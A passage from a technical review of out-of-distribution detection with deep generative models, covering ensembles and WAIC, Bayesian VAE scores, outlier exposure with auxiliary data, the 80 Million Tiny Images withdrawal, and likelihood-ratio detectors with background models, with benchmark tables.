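*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) treats the computation needed to run an ensemble as the main obstacle. It studies models that generate an output from a given condition, and uses an ensemble to detect conditions outside the training range. Three flow matching models each produce a prediction, and the score is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. This avoids likelihoods and their units, but each prediction requires a separate numerical integration through the flow, an overhead the paper calls prohibitive for real-time use.

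Five has been the standard size for WAIC tests on images, in the original work and in every replication. Li and colleagues give computing cost as the reason for stopping at about that number. Evidence on larger ensembles comes from classifiers, which Ren and colleagues tested in groups of five, ten and twenty:

| Training data | OOD data | 1 classifier | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.851 | 0.857 |
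| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| Bacterial DNA | Later-discovered genera | 0.634 | 0.682 | 0.690 | 0.695 |

Most of the gain comes from the first five models. Going from five to twenty takes four times the compute and adds less than 0.02. These classifiers also learned from class labels, and the ensembles averaged their predictions without a variance penalty, so the figures are only a rough guide to density models.

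A larger ensemble would mainly reduce sampling error in the WAIC score. Under the same normal assumption, the standard error of the variance estimate falls from 71% of the true variance with five models to 32% with twenty and 20% with fifty. This helps if OOD inputs have higher true variance. If in-distribution and OOD inputs have about the same true variance, a larger ensemble would bring the WAIC ranking closer to the likelihood ranking, and the AUROC on SVHN would fall from 0.332 towards 0.105.

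### Cheaper substitutes for separate training

Several methods obtain many models from a single training run. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato do this for a Bayesian VAE with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that adds momentum and random noise to gradient training so that the parameters keep moving among good solutions instead of settling on one. They discard the first pass through the data, then save the parameters after each later pass. One version samples only the decoder and keeps a single encoder. The other samples both, because a single encoder can assign confident but wrong latent codes to unfamiliar images.

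They also replace the WAIC score. Given M sampled models, let w_m be model m's likelihood for x divided by the sum of all M likelihoods. The score is

D(x) = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_M²)

If we start with equal belief in each model and then observe x, the weights w_m are our updated beliefs. D is roughly the number of models that remain plausible. It equals M when all the models assign x the same likelihood and 1 when a single model has all the weight. A low D means that x would be informative about the parameters, and the detector flags x as OOD.

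| Method | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Held-out clothing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| WAIC, five VAEs | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |
| Bayesian VAE, decoder sampled | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| Bayesian VAE, both sampled | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |

These are large gains, and the method uses no outliers in training. But the colour-image benchmark uses SVHN for training and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, which is the easy direction for most density models. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato say that likelihood worked poorly for their VAEs on this pair but decently on the reverse. The results therefore don't show whether the method works in the reverse direction, where Glow and PixelCNN++ fail. The comparison with WAIC also changes both the sampling method and the score, so the improvement could come from either.

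The D score depends only on differences between the models' log-likelihoods, so if every model assigned an image the same extremely low likelihood, D would equal M and the detector would accept the image. D also saturates quickly, falling to about 1.0001 when the best model leads the next by only 10 nats. Image log-likelihoods run to thousands of nats, so models can easily differ by more than this on ordinary photographs, and the detector then has to rank images by tiny differences between scores near 1.

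*Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (2022) considers other ways to combine the sampled models. One is the entropy of the weights w_m, which saturates for the same reason as D. Another is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods, which keeps growing as the models disagree more. This is the square root of the WAIC score's variance term, without the mean term, so changing units doesn't affect how it ranks inputs.

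The same paper also tests stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) as a way to obtain the samples. SWAG records a network's parameters at several points late in training, fits a Gaussian to them, and draws new models from it. Plain weight averaging would not work here because it keeps only the mean of those parameters, which gives a single model and no disagreement to measure.

Monte Carlo dropout is even easier to set up. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time, so each random pattern of disabled units acts as a slightly different network. Choi and colleagues mention it as a method for classifiers. In a density model, the pattern has to stay fixed for the whole likelihood calculation, across every pixel of an autoregressive model or every integration step of a flow. Otherwise the result is not the density of any one model. The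 method also requires a network trained with dropout, which Bomatter and colleagues did not use in their flow matching models.

All these shortcuts save training time, but samples from one run tend to stay near one solution and may share more errors than separately trained models. Detection still takes almost as much computation, because each sampled model has to compute its own likelihood for every input.

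## Training on auxiliary outliers

Outlier exposure trains a model to score in-distribution data differently from auxiliary outliers, which are examples from outside the training distribution that the model should reject. The changed objective directly trains a density model to give some unfamiliar images a low likelihood, whereas an ensemble is trained in the ordinary way and relies on its members happening to disagree about such images.

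Hendrycks and colleagues published the method in 2018. It fixed much of the likelihood failure on SVHN, but the detector still raised far too many false alarms to be useful. Much of what researchers have since learned about the method's weaknesses comes from classifiers, which need class labels, so some of it may not apply to density models.

### How the loss works

The method adds a second term to whatever loss the model already uses:

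E_in[L(x)] + λ · E_aux[L_OE(x′, x)]

Here x is a training example, x′ is an auxiliary outlier and L is the original loss. L_OE penalises the model for scoring the outlier as normal, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

For a density model, L is the negative log-likelihood, nll(x) = −log p(x). The outlier loss compares one training image with one outlier:

L_OE = max{0, N + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out)}

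N is the number of pixels, which is 1,024 for a 32 × 32 image. Suppose a training photograph has an nll of 7,000 and an outlier has an nll of 5,000, close to Glow's averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The loss is then 1,024 + 7,000 − 5,000 = 3,024. Training can reduce it by making the photograph more likely, the outlier less likely, or both. The loss reaches zero only when the outlier's nll exceeds the photograph's by 1,024, so if the photograph's nll stays at 7,000, the outlier's has to rise to 8,024.

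Past that point the pair no longer affects training. If the loss were not cut off at zero, the model could keep lowering it by pushing the density of the outliers closer to zero, which would barely improve detection and could worsen the model's fit to the training data.

The entropy decomposition shows what this loss can change. Let A be the distribution of auxiliary outliers. If the loss is zero on every pair, then

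KL(A‖p) − KL(P‖p) ≥ N + H(P) − H(A)

Training can't change the entropies, so it can widen the gap only by changing the KL terms. If A and P don't overlap, the model can raise KL(A‖p) without fitting P any worse. Kirichenko and colleagues had pointed out that ordinary training doesn't determine where a model puts its leftover probability, and outlier exposure penalizes putting it on the auxiliary images. But the test outliers come from a third distribution, Q, and the method works only if KL(Q‖p) also rises, which the loss doesn't guarantee.

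For a classifier, L is the usual classification loss, and L_OE is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the classes and the classifier's predicted probabilities. With ten classes, L_OE is lowest, at 2.30, when the classifier gives each class a probability of 10%. If the classifier gives one class 99% and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the others, L_OE is about 6.12. At test time, the detector flags images whose highest class probability is low.

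### Results with density models

Hendrycks and colleagues started from a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for two epochs (passes through the training set). Their auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures from the web, after they had removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or its sister dataset CIFAR-100. They then tested the model on eight sources of outliers:

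| OOD data | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random two-valued pixels | 0.442 | 0.565 | 61.4% | 50.3% |
| Computer-drawn blobs | 0.932 | 0.995 | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 | 96.8% | 48.9% |
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 | 86.1% | 50.3% |
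| LSUN (scenes) | 0.764 | 0.909 | 76.9% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 0.658 | 0.837 | 66.6% | 46.4% |

SVHN accounts for about 42% of the total gain. Without it, the mean AUROC still rises from 0.729 to 0.848.

Although the AUROC on SVHN looks respectable, catching 95% of the house numbers still means rejecting 86.9% of the in-distribution photographs. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises the share of flagged images that are outliers as the threshold varies, helps explain why. On SVHN it rose from 9.7% to 60.0%, in a test with one outlier for every five in-distribution images, where guessing would give about 17%. Many house numbers therefore now have very high anomaly scores, but others still score lower than most photographs, so a threshold that catches them also flags most of the photographs.

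CIFAR-100 is hard for a different reason, because it contains the same sort of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but of different objects. The AUROC reached only 0.685, even though the auxiliary collection almost certainly included other pictures of those objects.

A classifier trained with labels did much better. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the same paper averaged an AUROC of 0.893 on these eight sources without auxiliary outliers, higher than the density model's average with them. Outlier exposure raised the classifier's average to 0.978 and cut its FPR95 on SVHN from 28.8% to 4.8%.

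The method worked better on some density models of text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models, which assign a probability to a sequence of words or characters, on the Penn Treebank corpus. They used Wikipedia articles as auxiliary outliers, and the outlier loss pushed the predicted distribution over the next word or character towards uniform. On emails, weblogs and other web text, the word model's mean AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.992. The character model improved less, from 0.775 to 0.863, and catching 90% of the weblog outliers with it still meant flagging essentially every in-distribution passage.

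### What the auxiliary data must be like

Distorted copies of the training images are the easiest outliers to make. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and trained a classifier to be uncertain about the noisy images, but it quickly learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers.

In theory, a classifier trained to separate data from uniform noise will eventually learn where the data density is high, a classical result cited in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022). But this takes too many examples in 3,072 dimensions, because practically every sample of uniform noise looks like television static. The classifier can separate static from photographs without learning anything about where the region of normal photographs ends.

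The choice of outliers also determines what the classifier treats as anomalous. Let p(x) be the density of normal examples and a(x) the density of auxiliary outliers. If training uses equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives x a probability of p(x) / (p(x) + a(x)) of being normal, which ranks inputs by p(x)/a(x). For an input that is extremely rare under both densities, the training data provide almost no information about this ratio, so the network has to extrapolate.

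Generated images worked slightly better than noise as auxiliary outliers. A GAN trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary raised the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real web images then raised the average to 0.972.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and adding more classes barely helped. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier, even though they contain 50,000 training images. But 50,000 images from the far more varied web collection worked almost as well as the roughly 800,000 used in many of the experiments.

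The outliers also have to be hard enough to tell apart from the training data. If the two datasets differ in some trivial way, the network can satisfy the loss by learning that difference. In the text experiments, formatting could distinguish the two datasets, and detection improved significantly once the experimenters processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training text. Giving more weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly weakened detection of noise.

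Another problem is that some images collected from the web belong to the training distribution. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that removing these by hand is expensive. If they stay in, image content no longer reliably separates the training set from the auxiliary set, and a classifier can rely instead on low-level differences, such as camera or file format. It then does badly on outliers from a new source. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because a large web collection without the CIFAR images still contains other pictures of cats and trucks, and outlier exposure trains the model to reject them.

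Peng and colleagues try to sort the auxiliary images automatically. After some initial training, they compute a confidence score for every labelled image and set two thresholds from the distribution of those scores. Auxiliary images above the upper threshold join the in-distribution training set with the classifier's predicted labels, and those below the lower threshold become outliers. They leave images between the thresholds out of training, reasoning that a wrongly sorted image does more harm than a missing one. They repeat the sorting as the classifier improves, and report better detection than earlier methods on two benchmarks. The procedure relies on class predictions, so a density model trained on unlabelled images would need another way to sort the auxiliary images.

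### Learning from a few outliers, or only one

Liznerski and colleagues got good results with far fewer outliers. Their main test treats one class, such as aeroplanes, as normal and the dataset's other classes as anomalies, and repeats this for each class. With a full auxiliary dataset, an ordinary classifier trained to separate the normal class from random images averaged an AUROC of 0.961 on CIFAR-10 and 0.977 on 30 ImageNet classes. The best earlier method that used no outliers had scored 0.943 and 0.916. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat that earlier method on ImageNet.

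They also tried a one-class method, which trains a network to map normal images close to a central point and outliers away from it. This method did better than the classifier with few outliers, but the classifier overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet.

With a single training outlier, the one-class method's performance depended heavily on which image was used. An evolutionary search for the most helpful image reached an AUROC of 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes. The least helpful image gave 0.433 on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing. The search scored each candidate by its AUROC on the test anomalies, which someone building a real detector wouldn't have. The experiment therefore shows that one image can provide a lot of useful information, but it doesn't offer a practical way to find that image.

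They also tested a detector that uses no outliers. It relies on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs, and compares an image with two phrases, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something". It scored 0.985 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.590 on handwritten digits. Fine-tuning CLIP on normal images and auxiliary outliers raised the scores to 0.996 and 0.960. The version without outliers still depends on a much larger external dataset, and the user has to be able to name what is normal.

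These findings seem to contradict the earlier ones about variety. Liznerski and colleagues found that even one CIFAR-100 class could supply useful outliers. A network trained to tell cars from beavers became decent at detecting things that aren't cars. The difference is probably due to the normal data, since a single class is compact and almost any contrasting image helps to define its boundary. When they made the normal data more varied by combining all the classes but one, the methods needed more outliers to do well. A density model of all of CIFAR-10 also has to cover varied normal data, so the success with 256 outliers is weak evidence about how many it would need.

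In some settings, random photographs hardly help because they contain little information about what an anomaly, such as a damaged screw, looks like. For factory products with small defects, changing the number of ImageNet outliers made little difference. With the full set, the one-class method scored around 0.70 and the classifier 0.66, while the best specialised detector reached about 0.99.

### When the real outliers are different

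The outliers a detector is used on will rarely come from the same source as its auxiliary outliers. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch among the main limitations of outlier exposure, along with possible loss of classifier accuracy and failures on outliers that closely resemble the training classes.

The original experiments already included such failures. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, using ImageNet pictures as the auxiliary outliers. Its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis rose from 0.827 to 0.999, but for 69 further kinds of scene it rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. Outlier exposure raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images only from 0.754 to 0.757.

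Training on auxiliary outliers may not help a model detect outliers that look very different from them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment with a CIFAR-10 classifier and auxiliary outliers from Tiny ImageNet-597, a set of small ImageNet pictures. Training on these outliers improved detection on most of the test sets that contained new kinds of object, but not on MNIST digits. The paper suggests that MNIST is too unlike natural photographs for features learned from the auxiliary outliers to help detect the digits.

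A related design gives the classifier an extra class for outliers. In the same paper, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, since they look like cups, but did not do the same for hamsters and mice. The experiment shows that the network had learned to recognise things resembling cups and skyscrapers. The earlier results on variety would predict a poor outcome from training with only two kinds of outlier.

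*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader comparison on a standard benchmark. Near outliers are new kinds of object in similar photographs, and far outliers differ more in appearance. The last column shows the result of the paper's own method, which relabels the outliers.

| Training data | Outliers | Plain classifier | Outlier exposure | Relabelled outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.956 |
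| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.892 |

The figures are AUROCs. Outlier exposure helped a good deal on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, it slightly improved detection of near outliers but worsened detection of far ones. The auxiliary outliers for ImageNet were the other 800 classes of the standard 1,000-class dataset. They resemble the near outliers more than the far ones, which may explain why only near-outlier detection improved.

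At a larger scale, outlier exposure can do worse than detectors that use no outliers. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared it with Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as training data, Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 0.881 and standard outlier exposure 0.816. The two detectors used networks with different classification accuracies, which complicates the comparison, but the outlier exposure network was more accurate (75.9% against 68.7%), so a weaker classifier can't explain its lower AUROC. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure did better than Mahalanobis++, with 0.975 against 0.959.

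### The effect on generalisation

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate under covariate shift, a change that alters the input but not its correct label. For example, fog changes how a truck looks in a photograph, but the correct label is still "truck". Researchers usually want a classifier to classify such images correctly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. The test images included photographs of the same kinds of objects from two other datasets, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixelation. Accuracy was over 10% lower with outlier exposure, probably because it trains the network to be uncertain on a large and varied set of images, and a foggy truck may have more in common with those images than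 with the clean trucks in the training data.

The effect on ordinary test images is less clear. The same paper also reports a significant loss of accuracy on these, but Wan and colleagues, who used the same network design, training set and source of outliers, measured a drop from 95.06% to only 94.63%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that fine-tuning with outliers raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, while training with them from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Accuracy on ordinary images evidently falls only slightly in some training set-ups. The loss of over 10% was measured on shifted images, so these results don't contradict it.

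Outlier exposure could cause a similar problem for a density model, even though the model has no classification accuracy to lose. If exposure makes it assign low likelihoods to a wide range of unfamiliar images, it may also flag foggy trucks. These flags are correct under the strict definition of OOD data, since the foggy images come from a different source, but an operator who wants the system to keep working in fog would count them as false alarms.

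### Relabelled and synthetic outliers

Several recent methods try to make better use of outliers or to do without real ones. Wan and colleagues argue that the uniform target discards useful information. A school bus is an outlier for a network trained only on cats, dogs and trucks, but it is more like a truck than a cat. Training the network to assign equal probability to all three labels interferes with features it needs for recognising trucks.

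The network can also be trained towards a softened version of its own prediction instead of a uniform target. The network produces a number for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the logits for a school bus are 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 3 for truck. The probabilities are then about 5%, 5% and 91%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 first gives about 21%, 21% and 58%, which is much less confident but keeps the classes in the same order. A second loss term adjusts the temperature to bring the softened target closer to uniform.

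Relabelling improved most on standard outlier exposure for far outliers on CIFAR-100, where it raised AUROC from 0.814 to 0.860. It also restored accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, from 85.78% to 86.49%, slightly above the plain classifier's 86.37%. But it only partly reversed the harm to far-outlier detection on ImageNet, where its AUROC of 0.892 remained below the plain classifier's 0.901.

Shen and colleagues use the network's internal features instead of its predictions. They fit one small set of directions to the features of in-distribution images and another to those of auxiliary outliers. The detector reconstructs an image's features from each set and treats the image as suspicious if the outlier directions give the smaller error. With all of ImageNet as training data, the method reached an AUROC of 0.911, higher than both Mahalanobis++ and standard outlier exposure.

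Two further tests show how much the method depends on its data. A version that modelled only the outliers scored 0.701, while one that modelled only the in-distribution features scored 0.906, so modelling the auxiliary outliers alone was a poor way to detect new ones. When the training data and the auxiliary outliers came from different classes of the same ImageNet collection, the new method's AUROC was 0.808, lower than the 0.858 of standard outlier exposure, although the new method still accepted fewer outliers at a fixed threshold.

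Wang and colleagues make their outliers from the training data. Late in training, a classifier's features for each class tend to cluster tightly around their average, and these class averages tend to be about equally far from the overall centre. The method mixes the features of two images from different classes, such as a cat and a truck, in random proportions. The mixture lies between the classes, where confusing outliers are also likely to lie. An added component trains the network to place these mixtures closer to the centre than real features. The component is not used at test time, when the detector applies standard scores to the reshaped features.

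Training on mixtures of known classes, with no real outliers, reportedly gives results competitive with the best outlier-exposure methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes. This would remove the need to collect auxiliary data and the problem of contaminated web images. The method still assumes that real outliers will resemble such mixtures, and it needs class labels to make the mixtures. The PixelCNN++ model in the original experiments had no labels, so it couldn't use this method or the relabelling method without changes.

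### What outlier exposure has in its favour

Outlier exposure is still a legitimate method. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their auxiliary outliers separate from the test outliers and used the same fine-tuned model for every source of test outliers, whereas some earlier detectors used different settings for each. They did use outliers to choose λ, but these were noise and corrupted training images. A house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at detecting emojis, so the benefit can extend well beyond the kind of outlier used in training.

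The method also adds little training time. PixelCNN++ needed only two epochs of fine-tuning, while an ensemble of five needs four more complete training runs. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, Shen and colleagues measured 14.1 seconds per epoch, or less than two and a half minutes for the full ten epochs. Detection takes no longer, because there is still one model and one score. Training with outliers from the start takes longer than fine-tuning but can work better. In the original CIFAR-10 classifier experiments, it reduced the average FPR95 to 6.15%, compared with 9.50% after fine-tuning.

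Suitable outliers are easy to find in large numbers for photographs and English text. Outlier exposure is much less attractive for factory inspection, because the useful outliers would be other industrial images, and few of these are public.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The collection used for the original CIFAR results is no longer available. Its creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman, withdrew it in June 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its category labels included racist and misogynistic slurs and that some of its images were offensive. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. The slurs came from an automated process that took nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and downloaded the images that search engines returned for each one. The creators decided against cleaning the collection because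 there were too many images to check by hand, and at 32 × 32 pixels a person often can't tell what an image shows.

Outlier exposure uses the pictures without their labels, so the slurs had no direct effect on the detectors, but the training outliers may have included offensive pictures. Liznerski and colleagues still used the collection in 2022, acknowledging its offensive labels and explaining that they needed results comparable with earlier work.

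Researchers can't repeat the PixelCNN++ experiment exactly without ignoring the request from the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images to stop using the dataset. Newer work on CIFAR-10 uses other outliers. Shen and colleagues use Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and Wan and colleagues use the separate Tiny ImageNet-597. These may not be equivalent replacements. CIFAR-10's photographs were selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the original outliers matched the training data in source, size and processing, which left the model few trivial differences to learn. Tiny ImageNet pictures are 64 × 64 and must be shrunk, which can leave traces that a network detects. The improvement from 0.158 to 0.758 on SVHN was obtained with an unusually well-matched set of outliers, so a density model trained with a replacement might do better or worse. The withdrawal also affects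 likelihood-ratio detectors whose background model was trained on the same collection.

A replacement needn't be nearly as large. If 50,000 varied images are nearly enough, one person spending five seconds on each could check them all in about 70 hours, provided the original images are large enough to recognise. Liznerski and colleagues similarly argue for small sets because designers can select them carefully. They also warn that the choice of outliers can bias a model towards flagging particular things as anomalous, which would matter a great deal in automated surveillance.

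## Likelihood ratios with a second model

A likelihood-ratio detector scores each input with two density models. One learns the in-distribution data in the ordinary way. The other, called the background model, learns features that many datasets share, such as the smoothness of photographs. If b(x) is the background model's density, then

score(x) = log p(x) − log b(x)

and a low score marks the input as OOD. An image of a house number gets a high likelihood from a CIFAR-10 model partly because it is smooth. A good background model also gives smooth images a high likelihood, so the subtraction should remove their advantage.

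Researchers have trained background models on corrupted copies of the training set and on a large general image collection, and have also used file compressors as background models. Each approach has raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from about 0.1 to at least 0.75. But each can do worse than plain likelihood when the background model doesn't suit the outliers or the first model.

### What the subtraction removes

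Plain likelihood can fail when the OOD source Q has much lower entropy than the in-distribution source P. Applying the earlier entropy decomposition to the ratio gives

E_P[score] − E_Q[score] = [KL(P‖b) − KL(P‖p)] + [KL(Q‖p) − KL(Q‖b)]

The entropies of P and Q cancel. The first bracket is positive if p describes the in-distribution data better than b does, which ordinary training should ensure. The second bracket is positive only if b describes the OOD data better than p does. That depends on Q, which the designer doesn't know.

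A background model b that is merely broader than the training data is not enough, because b has to give high density to the misleading outliers. In the earlier Gaussian example, p matches P perfectly and Q is a slightly narrower copy of P. If b is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, the score is a constant minus (3/8)‖x‖², while log p(x) is a constant minus (1/2)‖x‖². Both decrease with distance from the centre, so adding b doesn't change the ranking. If b has a standard deviation of 0.9 instead, the score is a constant plus about 0.117‖x‖². The ranking reverses, and the detector separates the two sources almost perfectly.

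*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the ratio is the most powerful possible test when b is the true density of the OOD data. That density is unknown, so every practical version replaces it with a guess.

### Corrupted copies of the training data

Ren and colleagues divide an input x into a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. In a picture of a shirt, the black surround is background and the shirt is semantic. In text, very common words are background. If the two parts are independent, then p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S), and the score becomes

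log [p(x_B) / b(x_B)] + log [p(x_S) / b(x_S)]

The likelihood ratio is a useful detector if two assumptions hold. First, both models describe the background equally well, so p(x_B) ≈ b(x_B) and the background term vanishes. Second, p is more sharply peaked than b on the semantic part, because only p has learned those patterns. The method doesn't require anyone to mark the background pixels, because an autoregressive model's log-likelihood is a sum over pixels, so the background pixels' terms can cancel one by one.

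A small invented example shows how the ratio can change a ranking. Image A shows a piece of clothing and has 40 black background pixels and 60 object pixels. Image B shows a handwritten digit and has 80 black pixels and 20 stroke pixels. A model trained on clothing needs 0.1 bits for each black pixel, 4 bits for each clothing pixel and 6 bits for each stroke pixel. The background model also needs 0.1 bits for each black pixel, but it needs 6 bits for every other pixel. The log-likelihoods in base 2 are then:

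| | Image A (clothing) | Image B (digit) |
|---|---|---|
| log p(x) | −(4 + 240) = −244 | −(8 + 120) = −128 |
| log b(x) | −(4 + 360) = −364 | −(8 + 120) = −128 |
| Score | 120 | 0 |

Likelihood ranks the digit as more normal than the clothing because the digit has more black pixels, and the ratio reverses the order. This reversal depends on the background cancelling in the ratio. If b needed 3 extra bits for each black pixel, both images would score 240 and the detector couldn't tell them apart.

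To train the background model b, Ren and colleagues corrupt the training set with random substitutions, inspired by genetic mutation. They select each position of an input with probability μ and replace its value with one drawn at random from the 256 brightness levels for an image or the four letters for DNA. The right amount of corruption destroys the shapes of objects but keeps the overall statistics mostly intact. The background model has the same architecture as the first model. They sometimes also penalise large weights in b to discourage it from memorising detail. They choose μ and the strength of this penalty mainly with validation outliers.

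The substitutions prevent exact cancellation. With μ = 0.3, about 30% of black pixels in the corrupted images have a different value. At best, b therefore gives a black pixel in a black region a probability of about 0.7, which is a negative log-likelihood of 0.51 bits, while the pixel's negative log-likelihood under p can be close to zero. An error of this size would not change the ranking in the example above.

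### The genomics benchmark

The method came out of work on identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA, which could help doctors diagnose infections from a blood sample. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified. A classifier trained on only certain genera will assign these sequences to one of those genera, often with high confidence.

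The benchmark splits genera by discovery date to imitate this situation. Ren and colleagues train on the ten older genera, use sixty genera discovered from 2011 to 2015 as validation outliers, and test on the sixty newest. The in-distribution test sequences come from genomes released after the start of 2016 for the ten older genera. Each sequence has 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machine output, and each genus has 100,000 sequences.

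A recurrent network trained on the ten known genera predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using its likelihood to detect unfamiliar sequences gave an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. An unfamiliar sequence could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it contained no pattern specific to the known genera.

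The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content. Its AUROC was 0.732 with substitutions alone and 0.755 with the weight penalty added. The best competing method, an adapted version of ODIN, reached 0.697. At an 80% true positive rate, the ratio's false positive rate was 47.4%, compared with 66.1% for likelihood, so a laboratory using the ratio would still make many errors.

The ratio's performance also varied widely between genera. It scored 0.904 on *Moorea* but only 0.514 on *Leclercia* and 0.535 on *Lelliottia*, the two test genera closest genetically to the training data. Close relatives probably share many DNA patterns with the known genera, so their semantic part would look familiar too. An ensemble of 20 classifiers trained on genus labels scored 0.807 on *Leclercia* and 0.866 on *Lelliottia*. On *Dietzia*, however, the ensemble scored 0.306 and the ratio 0.796, so neither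 method can safely replace the other.

### Results on images

Ren and colleagues found a similar confound in images. For a PixelCNN++ model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.85. Handwritten digits have more black pixels than pictures of clothing, so they got higher likelihoods. Per-pixel maps showed that the likelihood depended mostly on the black areas and the ratio mostly on the objects.

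Over ten training runs, the ratio raised the average AUROC on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.089 to 0.973 with substitutions alone, and to 0.994 with the weight penalty. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it raised the average from 0.095 to 0.931, and the penalty made no difference. The WAIC score, using five density models, reached only 0.221 and 0.146 in the same experiments. The ratio's results are somewhat sensitive to details of the network, since rescaling the pixel values before feeding them to PixelCNN++ lowered the Fashion-MNIST result to 0.936.

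Corrupted data were much less useful for training a classifier directly. A network trained to tell clean images from corrupted ones scored 0.455 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.508 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, about the same as guessing. Like the classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on noisy images, it had probably learned only to recognise the corruption. The two density models have to describe the whole image, and their likelihood ratio generalises better to other outliers.

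The Fashion-MNIST images with the lowest ratios were striped dresses and sandals with high ropes. These images are in-distribution, but a detector with a strict threshold would flag them. The ratio measures how strongly an image shows the patterns that p has learned, so it can be low for rare in-distribution items as well as for out-of-distribution ones.

### When the corruption doesn't suit the outliers

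Ren and colleagues tested one kind of corruption on two image pairs. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, tried four kinds on a wider range of outliers and found failures with every one. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and built background models from images with random substitutions or one of three kinds of blur. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, frequency blur keeps only an image's strongest frequency components, and matrix blur treats each colour channel as a matrix and discards its smallest components. They also dimmed and brightened the CelebA faces without changing their content.

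| Corruption | SVHN | Omniglot | CelebA | CelebA at 0.2× brightness | CelebA at 1.8× brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitution | 0.050 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.870 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.947 | 0.001 | 0.458 | 0.941 | 0.004 |
| Frequency blur | 0.938 | 0.033 | 0.373 | 0.822 | 0.371 |
| Matrix blur | 0.913 | 0.001 | 0.324 | 0.575 | 0.524 |

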